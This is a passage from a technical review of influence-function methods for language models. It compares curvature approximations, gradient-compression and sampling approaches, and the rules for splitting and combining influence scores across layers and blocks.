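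*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that even EK-FAC took too much memory for its 52-billion-parameter model. It therefore divided each layer's inputs and outputs into two halves and set to zero the entries of A and S that link the halves. For the Llama matrix, this would reduce EK-FAC's storage from 4.1 to 2.5 times the number of weights. On the 810-million-parameter model, scores with and without the split were highly correlated. Apart from this test, the paper did not use the split on its three smaller models.

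The linear approximation in the Gauss-Newton Hessian is a further limit. Some abilities may arise only when several weight matrices change together. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A linear approximation can't model how such a mechanism forms, even with an exact inverse of the Hessian.

### Which approximation costs the most accuracy?

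Going from the true Hessian to K-FAC takes four approximations, and Hong and colleagues measured how much each one degrades the results. They compared the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Because computing the exact Hessian required small networks, they trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels.

To measure error in the curvature, they multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, which returns the original gradient if the inverse is perfect. To measure the accuracy of the influence scores, they retrained each network on 100 random halves of the data, 50 times per half, and compared the predicted and actual rankings of the halves by their effect on a test image. This required about 5,000 retrained networks for each setting.

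More accurate curvature approximations generally gave more accurate influence scores. Each table cell gives a step's share of the total increase in curvature error, then its share of the total loss in ranking accuracy.

| Network and training | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, width 16, 10 epochs | 4%, 72% | 7%, 13% | 30%, −2% | 60%, 18% |
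| Depth 8, width 16, 100 epochs | 3%, 19% | 13%, 26% | 27%, 30% | 58%, 24% |
| Depth 8, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 0%, 5% | 8%, 47% | 51%, 9% | 41%, 39% |
| Depth 1, width 16, 100 epochs | 0%, 12% | 7%, 9% | 29%, 34% | 65%, 46% |
| Depth 4, width 16, 100 epochs | 0%, 40% | 9%, 25% | 39%, 12% | 52%, 24% |
| Depth 1, width 32, 100 epochs | 1%, 12% | 20%, 47% | 9%, 10% | 70%, 31% |
| Depth 1, width 64, 100 epochs | 4%, 19% | 22%, 25% | 39%, 21% | 35%, 35% |
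| Depth 1, width 128, 100 epochs | 9%, 14% | 20%, 43% | 26%, 10% | 45%, 32% |

Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC was the largest source of curvature error in six of the eight settings. However, it never accounted for more than 46% of the lost influence accuracy, and it was the largest contributor to that loss in only two settings. Hong and colleagues' own figures therefore do not support their conclusion that this step accounts for most of the loss. A small curvature error can cause a large loss of accuracy. After 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton step caused only 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the lost accuracy.

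EK-FAC avoids the K-FAC step. The block-diagonal step accounts for 63% to 77% of the remaining accuracy loss in three of the eight settings. This is a drawback for locating behaviour, because dividing a score cleanly among layers depends on the block-diagonal approximation.

These percentages are shares of a gap whose size varies. After 1,000 epochs, the methods gave similar accuracy, so even a large share of the gap was a modest loss. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to them. They found that curvature between layers grew strongly with depth, so ignoring it may cause larger errors in models with dozens of layers. But they also cite a proof that this curvature becomes negligible as the number of possible outputs grows, and language models have tens of thousands of possible output tokens. The proof covers only linear models and networks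 with one hidden layer, before training. The experiments used no damping and instead discarded directions with curvature below 10⁻⁴, so the shares could differ in a damped calculation.

An iterative solver that builds on EK-FAC can recover some of the accuracy. ASTRA (2025) uses EK-FAC to rescale the series that LiSSA computes, so that directions of high and low curvature converge at more similar speeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that ASTRA gives more accurate results and needs less tuning. But a solver that restores the curvature between layers also makes the layer totals ambiguous again.

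### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Some of the 2023 queries were replies from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculation used pretrained models. It could therefore help explain how pretraining made a reply possible, but not why the assistant gave that reply rather than another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to trace a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data.

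They assume that fine-tuning stays near the pretrained weights θ_pt, as if it minimised

L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss and α sets the strength of the pull. Giving a pretraining example z more weight moves θ_pt by −H_pt⁻¹∇L(z, θ_pt) per unit of weight, as in the ordinary formula. The fine-tuned weights θ_ft are tied to θ_pt, so they move too. If θ_pt moves by Δ, θ_ft moves by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹Δ. The influence score is therefore

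I_f(z) = −α ∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

The formula takes the query gradient from the fine-tuned model and the training gradient from the pretrained one, so it works even if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, for example to turn a language model into a classifier. Bao and colleagues drop the leading α, which does not affect the ranking of examples, and use a separate EK-FAC approximation for each Hessian. They include the attention as well as the MLP matrices.

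When the pretrained weights move in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of that movement carries over to the fine-tuned weights. With α = 10⁻⁴, all of the movement carries over in a flat direction, but only about 0.01% does in a direction with curvature 1. The score therefore gives most weight to directions that the fine-tuning data barely constrains.

With block-diagonal curvature, the score still splits into one total per weight matrix. But those totals now depend on the choice of coordinates, even without damping, because the penalty measures distance in the weights' own units.

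Bao and colleagues first tested ordinary EK-FAC influence on a small transformer with about 1.6 million MLP and attention weights. For each of ten queries, they ranked 500 training examples and compared the ranking with one from conjugate gradients.

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | (reference) | none | 914 seconds |
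| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 1.25 hours |
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention | 0.61 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP only | 0.52 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product, no curvature | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |

Including preparation, EK-FAC takes less total computation than conjugate gradients from the fifth query onward. The correlation of 0.61 between the two methods shows moderate agreement, but the conjugate-gradient results are also approximate because those runs used small batches of data.

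Leaving out attention lowers the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative fall of 14.5%, which makes the ranking noticeably worse in this small model. Bao and colleagues report the same figure, 14.5%, as the attention weights' share of the influence. Since these weights make up 25% of the parameters, they conclude that an analysis of a large model can focus on MLP weights. But a fall in correlation does not measure how much of the influence passes through the attention weights.

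A comparison of two pairs of models supports the assumption that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights. Between BLOOM-560m and BLOOMZ-560m, and between Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b, the distance between the weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. However, the original fine-tuning did not include the penalty in the formula.

The main test of the two-stage formula ranked sentences by their influence on BLOOMZ-560m's answers to factual questions, such as where a person was born. A good method should put sentences that state the fact near the top. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage score did better than word overlap, the gradient dot product and ordinary influence computed on the fine-tuned model. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the two influence methods and the gradient dot product performed about equally, because heavy damping removes most of the effect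 of curvature.

Even the best results were far from perfect retrieval, though some of the failures may have causes other than the method. BLOOMZ-560m had the correct answer among its top three guesses for only 46% of the questions, and a sentence stating a fact may have little influence on a model that never learned it. Even when the model did learn a fact, it may have learned it from text other than a given sentence that states it.

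The largest model Bao and colleagues tried was dolly-v2-3b, which has about three billion parameters. They fitted the pretraining curvature on roughly 0.33% of a public copy of its pretraining data, and two 80 GB GPUs were enough. When they asked where fortune cookies came from, the model answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but it says they are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The match in topic is weak evidence for the influence scores, because the researchers had already narrowed the candidates to documents similar in meaning to the query.

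## Which cheaper methods still show where in the network the influence lies?

EK-FAC needs a curvature fit for every model and a gradient for every training example it scores. Methods that need less compute avoid some of that work by discarding information, which can include where in the network the influence lies. Such a method can help locate responsible parameters only if its score is still a sum of terms that belong to particular weights or blocks.

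### Gradient dot products

The simplest shortcut leaves out the curvature. One step of gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, changes f by about −η∇f·∇L(z). TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up such products over checkpoints c saved during training:

−Σ_c η_c ∇f(θ_c)ᵀ∇L(z, θ_c)

This avoids fitting and inverting a curvature matrix. It still requires computing the training gradients, with another pass over the data for each extra checkpoint.

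A dot product is a sum of one term per parameter, so the score splits across parameters in only one way, and block totals add up to the full score without a block-diagonal approximation. But the shares depend on how the weights are scaled. In the earlier ReLU example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones halves both gradients in the dot product for the incoming weights and doubles both for the outgoing ones. The incoming shares fall to a quarter and the outgoing shares quadruple, so the ratio between them changes sixteenfold. An undamped inverse Hessian would cancel this effect.

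Leaving out curvature can also make the total much less accurate. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on random subsets of the training data and measured how well each method's summed scores predicted the results. With the same compressed gradients, the correlation was 0.06 without curvature and 0.31 with it.

For unlearning, Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, score each example to be forgotten by the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient of the data to be kept, then put less weight on forgetting the examples with high scores. They argue that Hessian-based influence equals a rescaled version of this score plus an error, which they bound by the spread of the Hessian's curvatures. The error is small if all the curvatures lie between 1 and 1.1, because the inverse Hessian then scales every direction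 by nearly the same amount, but if they range from 0.001 to 1, it scales some directions by 1,000 times as much as others. Large networks seem closer to having this wide spread, since Li and colleagues cite several studies that found a few directions of high curvature and many with curvature close to zero.

### Projecting the gradients

Projection makes gradients small enough to store and reuse. It replaces a gradient g of D numbers with the k numbers in Pg, where P is a k-by-D matrix of random numbers. Dot products between projected gradients typically differ from the originals by about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1% of that product when k = 10,000.

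TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) projects the whole gradient to k dimensions and corrects for curvature with a k-by-k matrix. It also averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*).

Every number in Pg mixes all D parameters, so TRAK's score no longer has a separate term for each weight or layer. Multiplying Pg by the transpose of P gives an estimate of each weight's gradient entry, but the estimates are too noisy to use. For seven billion gradient entries of similar size and k = 10,000, the noise in each estimate would be about 840 times as large as the entry.

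LoGra (2024) avoids this by projecting each weight matrix separately. It multiplies the matrix's gradient G by a small random matrix on each side:

G̃ = P_outᵀ G P_in

For the 4,096-by-11,008 matrix from the previous section, shrinking each side by a factor of 128 leaves 32 × 86 = 2,752 numbers instead of 45 million. LoGra projects the layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them together, so it never constructs G. It also corrects for curvature one matrix at a time, so, like EK-FAC, it ignores curvature between matrices. The final score is a sum with one term per weight matrix, but LoGra can't separate attention heads that share a matrix, because the projection mixes them.

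LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, compresses LoGra's gradients further. When they used LoGra to answer 1,000 queries on GPT2-small, loading stored gradients took 96% of the time. LoRIF therefore stores each projected matrix as the product of two thin ones. At rank 1, a 32 × 86 matrix takes 118 numbers (32 + 86) instead of 2,752. LoRIF also keeps only the directions of largest curvature and treats the rest as having no curvature beyond the damping. These savings allow the initial projection to shrink the gradients less, which improved accuracy more than a higher rank did for the same storage.

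The table gives their results for 487 queries on GPT2-small, with about 233,000 training examples.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| Projected dot product, no curvature | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
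| LoRIF, rank 1 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |

The query times exclude the initial pass that computes and stores the gradients, so the advantage over EK-FAC is largest when many batches of queries reuse those gradients.

Retraining larger models took too much compute, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. On OLMo-3-7B, the rise was 0.41% for the projected dot product, 0.55% for LoGra and 0.99% for LoRIF, which used less than half as much storage as the other two. On Apertus-70B, it was 0.18% for LoGra and 0.39% for LoRIF. This test covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples but no pretraining data. TrackStar, a related method, has covered a full pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Kreer and colleagues note that TrackStar's stored gradients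 can take up 87 terabytes.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses LoRIF's compression to choose training documents whose gradients align with those of a target set. Its rank-1 version stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* compresses gradients in a way that takes curvature into account from the start. Its method, EOGP, rescales each gradient by the square root of the inverse curvature and keeps the EK-FAC directions with the highest curvature. It then looks for the combinations of those directions along which training gradients vary most, which partly repairs EK-FAC's fixed eigenvectors. For every weight matrix u, it stores the signs b_u of the resulting coordinates and one number s_u for their average size. The score is

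Σ_u s_u (q̃_u · b_u)

where q̃_u is the query gradient after the same projection, at full precision. Each term belongs to one matrix, so EOGP reports location as finely as LoGra.

On a model with 32 billion parameters, EOGP stored 116 KB per training example instead of 62 GB. On GPT-2, it predicted the results of retraining better with 96 KB per example than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method did with 1,536 KB. At 32 billion parameters, the researchers could only check EOGP's scores against EK-FAC, which uses the same block-diagonal approximation.

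All these tests measure the total score, so they don't show that each matrix received the right part of it.

### Influence within adapters

Calculating influence only for LoRA's added weights also saves computation, as in the Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B calculations described earlier. LoRA adds a product BA of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it adapts.

DataInf (Kwon et al., 2024) reduces computation further by replacing the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. Each training gradient r contributes a matrix rrᵀ + λI, whose inverse has a simple formula, so the method needs no iterative solver. The result is approximate. For a single weight with training gradients of 1 and 3 and λ = 1, the correct inverse is 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17, while DataInf gives (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.30.

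An adapter score can be split by layer, which may show where fine-tuning made a change that matters to the query, but it doesn't locate anything in the original weights. Individual entries of the adapter matrices A and B are also hard to interpret because A and B can change without changing their product. The same is true of an attention head's value and output matrices.

LoGra's software also attaches small LoRA-like modules, but it uses them only to project the gradients of the original weights, so its scores do cover those weights.

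*Influcoder* (2026) trains a separate, compact model to reproduce the rankings that adapter gradients give. The compact model can score a large collection without computing a gradient for every document. But because its scores come from a different network, splitting them by layer would not show where influence lies in the original one.

### Sampling instead of inverting

The local Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues developed in 2025, replaces the inverse Hessian with random sampling. It considers many parameter settings near the trained one, θ*, and gives each a probability proportional to

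exp(−Σₖ L(zₖ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

Settings that fit the training data well and stay near θ* are the most likely, and γ controls how strongly the distribution favours nearby settings. The influence of z on f is then

−Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Giving z more weight makes settings with a low loss on z more likely. If f also tends to be low in those settings, its average falls.

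The score matches the ordinary influence formula, with γ as damping, when the training loss is quadratic in the parameters and both f and the loss on z are linear. The covariance matrix of the sampled parameters is then (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss, and the score is −∇fᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇L(z). For a real network, the score also reflects curvature in f and in the loss on z, which the ordinary formula ignores.

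The sampling works as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ* and adds random noise.
3. Record the loss on every training example of interest and every query.
4. Repeat many times, then calculate how the recorded losses vary together.

Kreer and colleagues compared this sampling method with EK-FAC on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, using four A100 GPUs. They scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries and took 2,000 samples. On the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used about the same peak GPU memory. EK-FAC's fitted curvature also took up 41 GiB of disk for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, whereas sampling needs to store only the recorded losses.

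The small number of sequences strongly favours sampling. EK-FAC spent much of its time fitting curvature on a million texts, but it can reuse that fit and then needs only one gradient per sequence. Sampling has to run every training sequence through all 2,000 settings, and those forward passes take as much computation as roughly 670 gradients per sequence. If fitting accounted for nearly all of EK-FAC's time, sampling would lose its hundredfold advantage at about 40,000 sequences. Sampling is more attractive for detailed analysis of a few texts, since a single run gives the influence of every training token on every query token.

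There is also little evidence that the faster scores are accurate for language models. On an image classifier with two million parameters, sampling predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took five times as long. On the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the correlation with retraining results was 0.22 for EK-FAC, 0.20 for a plain gradient dot product and 0.11 for sampling, even after a wide search for good settings. Each figure had a standard deviation of at least 0.1. The 2.8-billion-parameter results include sensible examples, such as a strong link between "She" and the French "elle", but no retraining test.

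Sampling only one block's weights, with the rest held fixed, gives a score for that block. In the earlier two-parameter example, with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], q = (1, 0), r = (1, 1) and no damping, sampling both parameters gives 1/3, the correct total. Sampling only parameter 1 gives 1/2, and sampling only parameter 2 gives zero. These two scores match those from the block-diagonal approximation. So for a quadratic loss, sampling one block at a time ignores curvature between blocks but, apart from sampling error, gets the curvature inside each block right. K-FAC and EK-FAC also ignore curvature between blocks, and they only approximate the curvature inside each block.

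This requires a separate sampling run for every block, or 32 runs for a 32-layer model. Kreer and colleagues already sample subsets of the weights, varying only attention weights in most of their language experiments and both attention and MLP weights in the speed comparison. They did this to limit which weights the calculation covered, but did not divide scores among blocks.

Related research samples one component at a time. *Structural Inference* (2025) measures susceptibilities, which relate a change in the training data to a chosen part of the network rather than to a query. It sampled each attention head of a small language model separately, using ten A100 GPUs for about 20 hours to cover 29 checkpoints and several datasets. *Patterning* (2026) calculates a component's susceptibility to a single token in its context. The component is often an attention head but can be any suitable subset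 of the weights. The paper uses these scores to find the tokens that most engage an induction circuit, then gives those tokens more or less weight in training to change how the circuit forms. Susceptibilities provide information about location, but they don't divide one training example's influence on one answer layer by layer.

### Storing each example's effect on the weights

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, move the expensive work to before any query arrives. For each training example, they continue training from θ* for a few hundred steps with slightly more weight on that example, and again with slightly less. They store the two displacements of the parameters, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. The score for a query is then

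[f(θ* + Δ⁺) − f(θ* + Δ⁻)] / (2ε/N)

where ε/N is the change in the example's weight. Each simulated step adds another term of the series that LiSSA uses, so with enough steps and suitable damping the displacement approaches the ordinary influence formula. A query requires two forward passes per training example and no gradients. A cheaper version stores only Δ⁺ and uses −Δ⁺ in place of Δ⁻.

The displacement this method stores lists the estimated movement of every parameter separately and accounts for curvature between layers. Adding only one layer's part of the displacement to the model would give that layer's score, and the layer scores would add up to the total as long as f is nearly linear. Multiplying each weight's displacement by its entry in the query's gradient would give that weight's share. Ma and Nyarko tried neither calculation, but what they store makes both possible. Either would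 give the split by movement, which EK-FAC's usual order of calculation does not produce.

The method is still far from practical for large models. Each displacement takes as much storage as a gradient, so a million examples would again need 28 petabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model, even in the less demanding version. At 200 training steps per example, they would also need 200 million steps. Projecting the displacements to save space would again remove the information about where in the network the influence lies.

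Ma and Nyarko tested the method on a network with 110,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. Its correlation with retraining on random subsets was about 0.49, as good as or better than the competing methods. For removing single examples, the correlation was only about 0.02, comparable to the best alternatives.

### Can gradient size stand in for influence?

*AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource, Not Scale Alone* (McCoy, Wu and Butzin-Dozier, 2025) argues that gradient size is a good enough guide to which parameters matter. It proposes that developers publish gradient sizes for each part of a model, so that others can fine-tune only the parts with the largest gradients. This would work without computing curvature or searching through training data.

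Their argument starts from a formula with the same structure as an influence score, in which the inverse Fisher matrix sits between the gradient of the measured performance and the gradient of a data point. They assume that the Fisher matrix is block-diagonal and that the curvature inside each block b scales every gradient entry by the same factor, c_b. The influence in block b is then about c_b times the performance gradient, and sorting by gradient size gives nearly the same order as sorting by influence.

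Suppose a block has two weights that do not interact but have different curvatures, and the query and training gradients are both (2, 1).

| | Curvature | Gradient size | Share if curvature is uniform (1) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Weight 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by gradient size puts weight 1 first, but weight 2 contributes four times as much to the influence score. Ranking by gradient size can also misorder whole blocks. This block has a gradient of length 2.24 and a total score of 1.25. Another block, with curvature 1 and gradients of (1.5, 0), has a shorter gradient (1.5) but a higher score (2.25).

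Unequal curvature is likely to be common, because the Fisher diagonal is an average of squared gradients. If one weight has twice the slope of another on every example, it has four times the curvature, and their actual shares of the influence are equal. Ranking by gradient size still puts the first weight higher.

Gradient sizes alone would not show where the influence lies even if curvature were uniform inside each block, because comparing blocks also requires the factors c_b. An influence score depends on the training example's gradient as well as the query's. If the weights do not interact, a weight with a large query gradient contributes nothing to the influence of an example whose gradient at that weight is zero.

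The position paper by McCoy and colleagues has no experiments of its own and cites earlier studies for the claim that the errors are often small. Gradient size may well be useful for choosing what to fine-tune, where the aim is to find weights that can change performance quickly. It is a poor substitute for influence when the aim is to find where a particular example had its effect.

### Savings and location compared

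For each method, the table gives the largest model in the tests discussed so far. Some methods may have run on larger ones.

| Method | Main saving | Largest model | Finest location it can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product (TracIn) | No curvature matrix | 7 billion parameters, with projected gradients | Single weight, or weight matrix if projected; depends on the scale of the weights |
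| Whole-gradient projection (TRAK) | Small stored gradients | 2 million | None |
| Layer-by-layer projection (LoGra, LoRIF) | Small stored gradients, reused for every query | 70 billion | Weight matrix |
| One-bit projection (EOGP) | About one bit per stored coordinate | 32 billion | Weight matrix |
| Adapter influence (DataInf and similar) | Gradients for added weights only | 7 billion | Adapter on one weight matrix |
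| Local Bayesian influence function | No curvature matrix to fit or store | 2.8 billion | Any chosen group of weights, with one sampling run each |
| Forward-only method | No gradients at query time | 110,000 | Single weight |
| Gradient size | One gradient, no training examples | No experiments | Single weight, but not for a particular training example |

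## How should scores be combined over a block, and what have block-level scores found?

Scoring a block requires a rule for combining its parameters' scores into one number, and the choice of rule can determine which block looks most responsible. The table shows the results of four simple rules on three small blocks. The second column lists each parameter's share of one influence score.

| Block | Shares | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Signed average | Average absolute value |
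|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, −5, +1 | 1 | 11 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| B | six shares of +0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Block B has the highest signed sum, block C has the highest signed average, and block A comes first under both rules that ignore signs.

### Sums, absolute values and averages

The signed sum estimates how much the training example changes the query's measured quantity through that block, and the sums for all the blocks add up to the total influence. It doesn't depend on how one calculates the individual shares, provided the curvature between blocks is negligible. However, positive and negative shares cancel, so block A scores only 1 even though two of its parameters have large, opposite shares.

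Adding absolute values avoids cancellation, but the result then depends on how the score is divided between parameters. In the earlier two-parameter example, the shares sum to 1/3 under both splits. Splitting by movement gives 1/3 and 0, whose absolute values also sum to 1/3. Splitting by push gives 2/3 and −1/3, whose absolute values sum to 1. This difference comes only from an arbitrary choice about the order of calculation.

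The absolute sum also depends on how finely one divides the block. If the +5 and −5 in block A belong to one attention head and the +1 to another, the heads' totals are 0 and 1, so the absolute sum is 1 instead of 11. Dividing more finely can raise an absolute sum but never lower it, so absolute sums over layers, heads and single weights are different quantities.

Large blocks tend to score higher simply because they contain more weights. An MLP matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 has 2.7 times as many weights as an attention matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, so its absolute sum is 2.7 times as high if the average size of a share is the same in both. Signed sums are less sensitive to block size. If the signs of the shares were random and independent, the MLP matrix's signed sum would typically be 1.6 times as large, because such sums grow with the square root of the number of weights.

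Dividing by the number of weights corrects the absolute sum but overcorrects the signed sum, which would then typically be 1.6 times smaller for the MLP matrix. Averaging also gives a low score to a large block in which a few weights account for the whole effect. A block of 1,000 weights, where one has a share of 10 and the rest have zero, averages 0.01, while a block of ten weights with shares of 0.1 each averages 0.1, even though its total is only a tenth as large.

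One can also standardise a block's totals across training examples, as Dixon and colleagues do, but this removes any difference in scale between blocks.

None of these rules can identify which weights matter inside a block. A signed sum of 1 could come from shares of +5, −5 and +1, from one share of 1 and two zeros, or from three shares of 1/3. The individual shares can't identify the important weights either, because they depend on how the total is split.

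Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged over queries. If a layer's total is +3 for half the queries and −3 for the other half, its average is zero, even though the layer mattered for every query. Averaging the absolute values of the layer's totals would give 3.

### Ranks and votes

Averaging over layers also lets a few very large scores override all the others. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) proposed two alternatives for finding harmful training examples, which have low scores in their sign convention. Both use validation examples, which the model did not train on, as queries and skip any that the model gets wrong. The ranking rule orders the training examples from lowest score to highest for each pair of a layer and a validation example, then adds up each training example's ranks across all pairs. The voting rule gives k votes to the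 lowest-scoring training example in each pair, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero.

Suppose three layers score three training examples for one query.

| Training example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Sum of ranks | Votes (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | +50 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | +2 | +3 | −10 | −1.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Z | +3 | +2 | +1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

X has the lowest score in two of the three layers, but its score of +50 in the third makes it look the most helpful on average. Averaging therefore picks out Y as harmful, whereas ranking and voting pick out X.

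Ranking and voting can disagree when there are more examples. For example, one of ten training examples might score lowest in two layers and highest in the third, while another scores second-lowest in all three. The first example's ranks add up to 12 and the second's to 6, so ranking treats the second as more harmful. Voting with k = 2 treats the first as more harmful, by four votes to three, because it ignores how high an example scores once it is outside the bottom two.

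Both rules discard the size of the scores, so they can't measure how much influence passed through a layer. They can still help compare layers indirectly, by testing which layer's scores pick out the most harmful training examples.

### The dispute over which layers to use

Influence calculations often cover only some of a model's layers to save computation. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues argued that the first layer, which turns words into vectors called embeddings, gives better scores than later layers. Their argument, as Vitel and Chhabra describe it, starts from what they called the cancellation effect. When training examples pull a weight in opposite directions, the pulls cancel and the weight hardly moves. Yet each pull still enters a gradient dot product at full size, so a weight that barely changed in training can dominate the scores. Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation in a set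 of weights W by

C(W) = Σ |∇_W L(z)| / |ΔW|

where ΔW is the change in the weights and the sum runs over the training examples. If all the gradients point the same way, C is 1. If one weight has gradients of +5 and −4.9, and its change equals their sum, C is 9.9/0.1 = 99.

Vitel and Chhabra confirmed that the embeddings have the least cancellation. In RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), the average cancellation C was 2.2 for the embeddings and between 8.5 and 10.5 for the other groups of layers. In Mistral 7B, it was 3.5 for the embeddings and at least 15.6 elsewhere. But low cancellation did not predict useful scores. Across models, scoring methods and combining rules, the correlation between C and the accuracy of a model retrained on filtered data ranged from −0.4 to 0.3.

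A weight with high cancellation can still help separate mislabelled training examples from correctly labelled ones. Suppose a correctly labelled example has a slope of +5 along one weight and a mislabelled one has a slope of −5. The slopes cancel completely, so C is infinite. But for a query with a slope of +1 along that weight, the dot products are +5 and −5, which separate the two examples. Vitel and Chhabra prove that weights with high cancellation can improve the separation for some queries, and acknowledge that they can worsen it for others.

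For their main test, they used eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned a model on the faulty data, calculated influence scores from one group of layers at a time, and removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores. Then they fine-tuned the model again on the remaining data and measured its test accuracy. They repeated this with ten random seeds for RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B.

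The table gives the share of comparisons that each group of layers won against the others on the same task and seed, using averaged scores. The first figure is for DataInf and the second for TracIn, which here is a plain gradient dot product at one checkpoint. DataInf required too much computation to use on the embeddings.

| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
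| Embeddings | –, 54% | –, 44% | –, 40% | –, 50% |
| First quarter | 29%, 50% | 53%, 54% | 49%, 42% | 53%, 61% |
| Second quarter | 30%, 40% | 58%, 54% | 48%, 57% | 60%, 48% |
| Third quarter | 40%, 44% | 42%, 38% | 49%, 48% | 39%, 29% |
| Last quarter | 55%, 36% | 23%, 22% | 31%, 30% | 20%, 20% |
| Classification head | 36%, 17% | 18%, 17% | 16%, 22% | 20%, 20% |

These results are more mixed than Vitel and Chhabra's conclusion that middle attention layers are best. The first half of the network did best on Llama and Mistral, but on RoBERTa the last quarter did best for DataInf and the embeddings did best for TracIn. Yeh and colleagues studied one influence method on smaller models such as RoBERTa, so their finding may have been correct for the case they tested. Both groups agree that the final classification head is a poor choice when averaging scores.

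The comparison is also somewhat biased against the embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra froze them during fine-tuning and computed their gradients only afterwards, so the faulty labels never changed those weights. In the attention layers, they trained and scored only LoRA adapters, so the results don't locate responsible parameters among the original attention weights.

### How much did voting help?

On Mistral, the combining rule affected test accuracy more than the choice of layers did. The following accuracies, in per cent, are averages of Vitel and Chhabra's results over the eight tasks.

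| Scores from | TracIn, averaged | TracIn, votes | DataInf, averaged | DataInf, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 | – | – |
| Layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 78.2 |

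Removing 30% of the examples at random gave 73.6%. Removing every mislabelled example, plus enough correctly labelled ones to reach 30%, gave 81.9%. Averaging TracIn scores over all the layers was therefore worse than random removal, while voting closed more than half of the gap between random and ideal removal. With voting, every choice of layers gave between 77.1% and 78.8%. Much of the apparent difference between layers seems to come from the effect of a few extreme scores on the average, not from what the layers' gradients contain.

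Skipping the validation examples that the model got wrong can't explain the gain by itself. Ranking skips them too, but with TracIn scores from layers 0 to 7 it gave 74.0%, slightly less than averaging.

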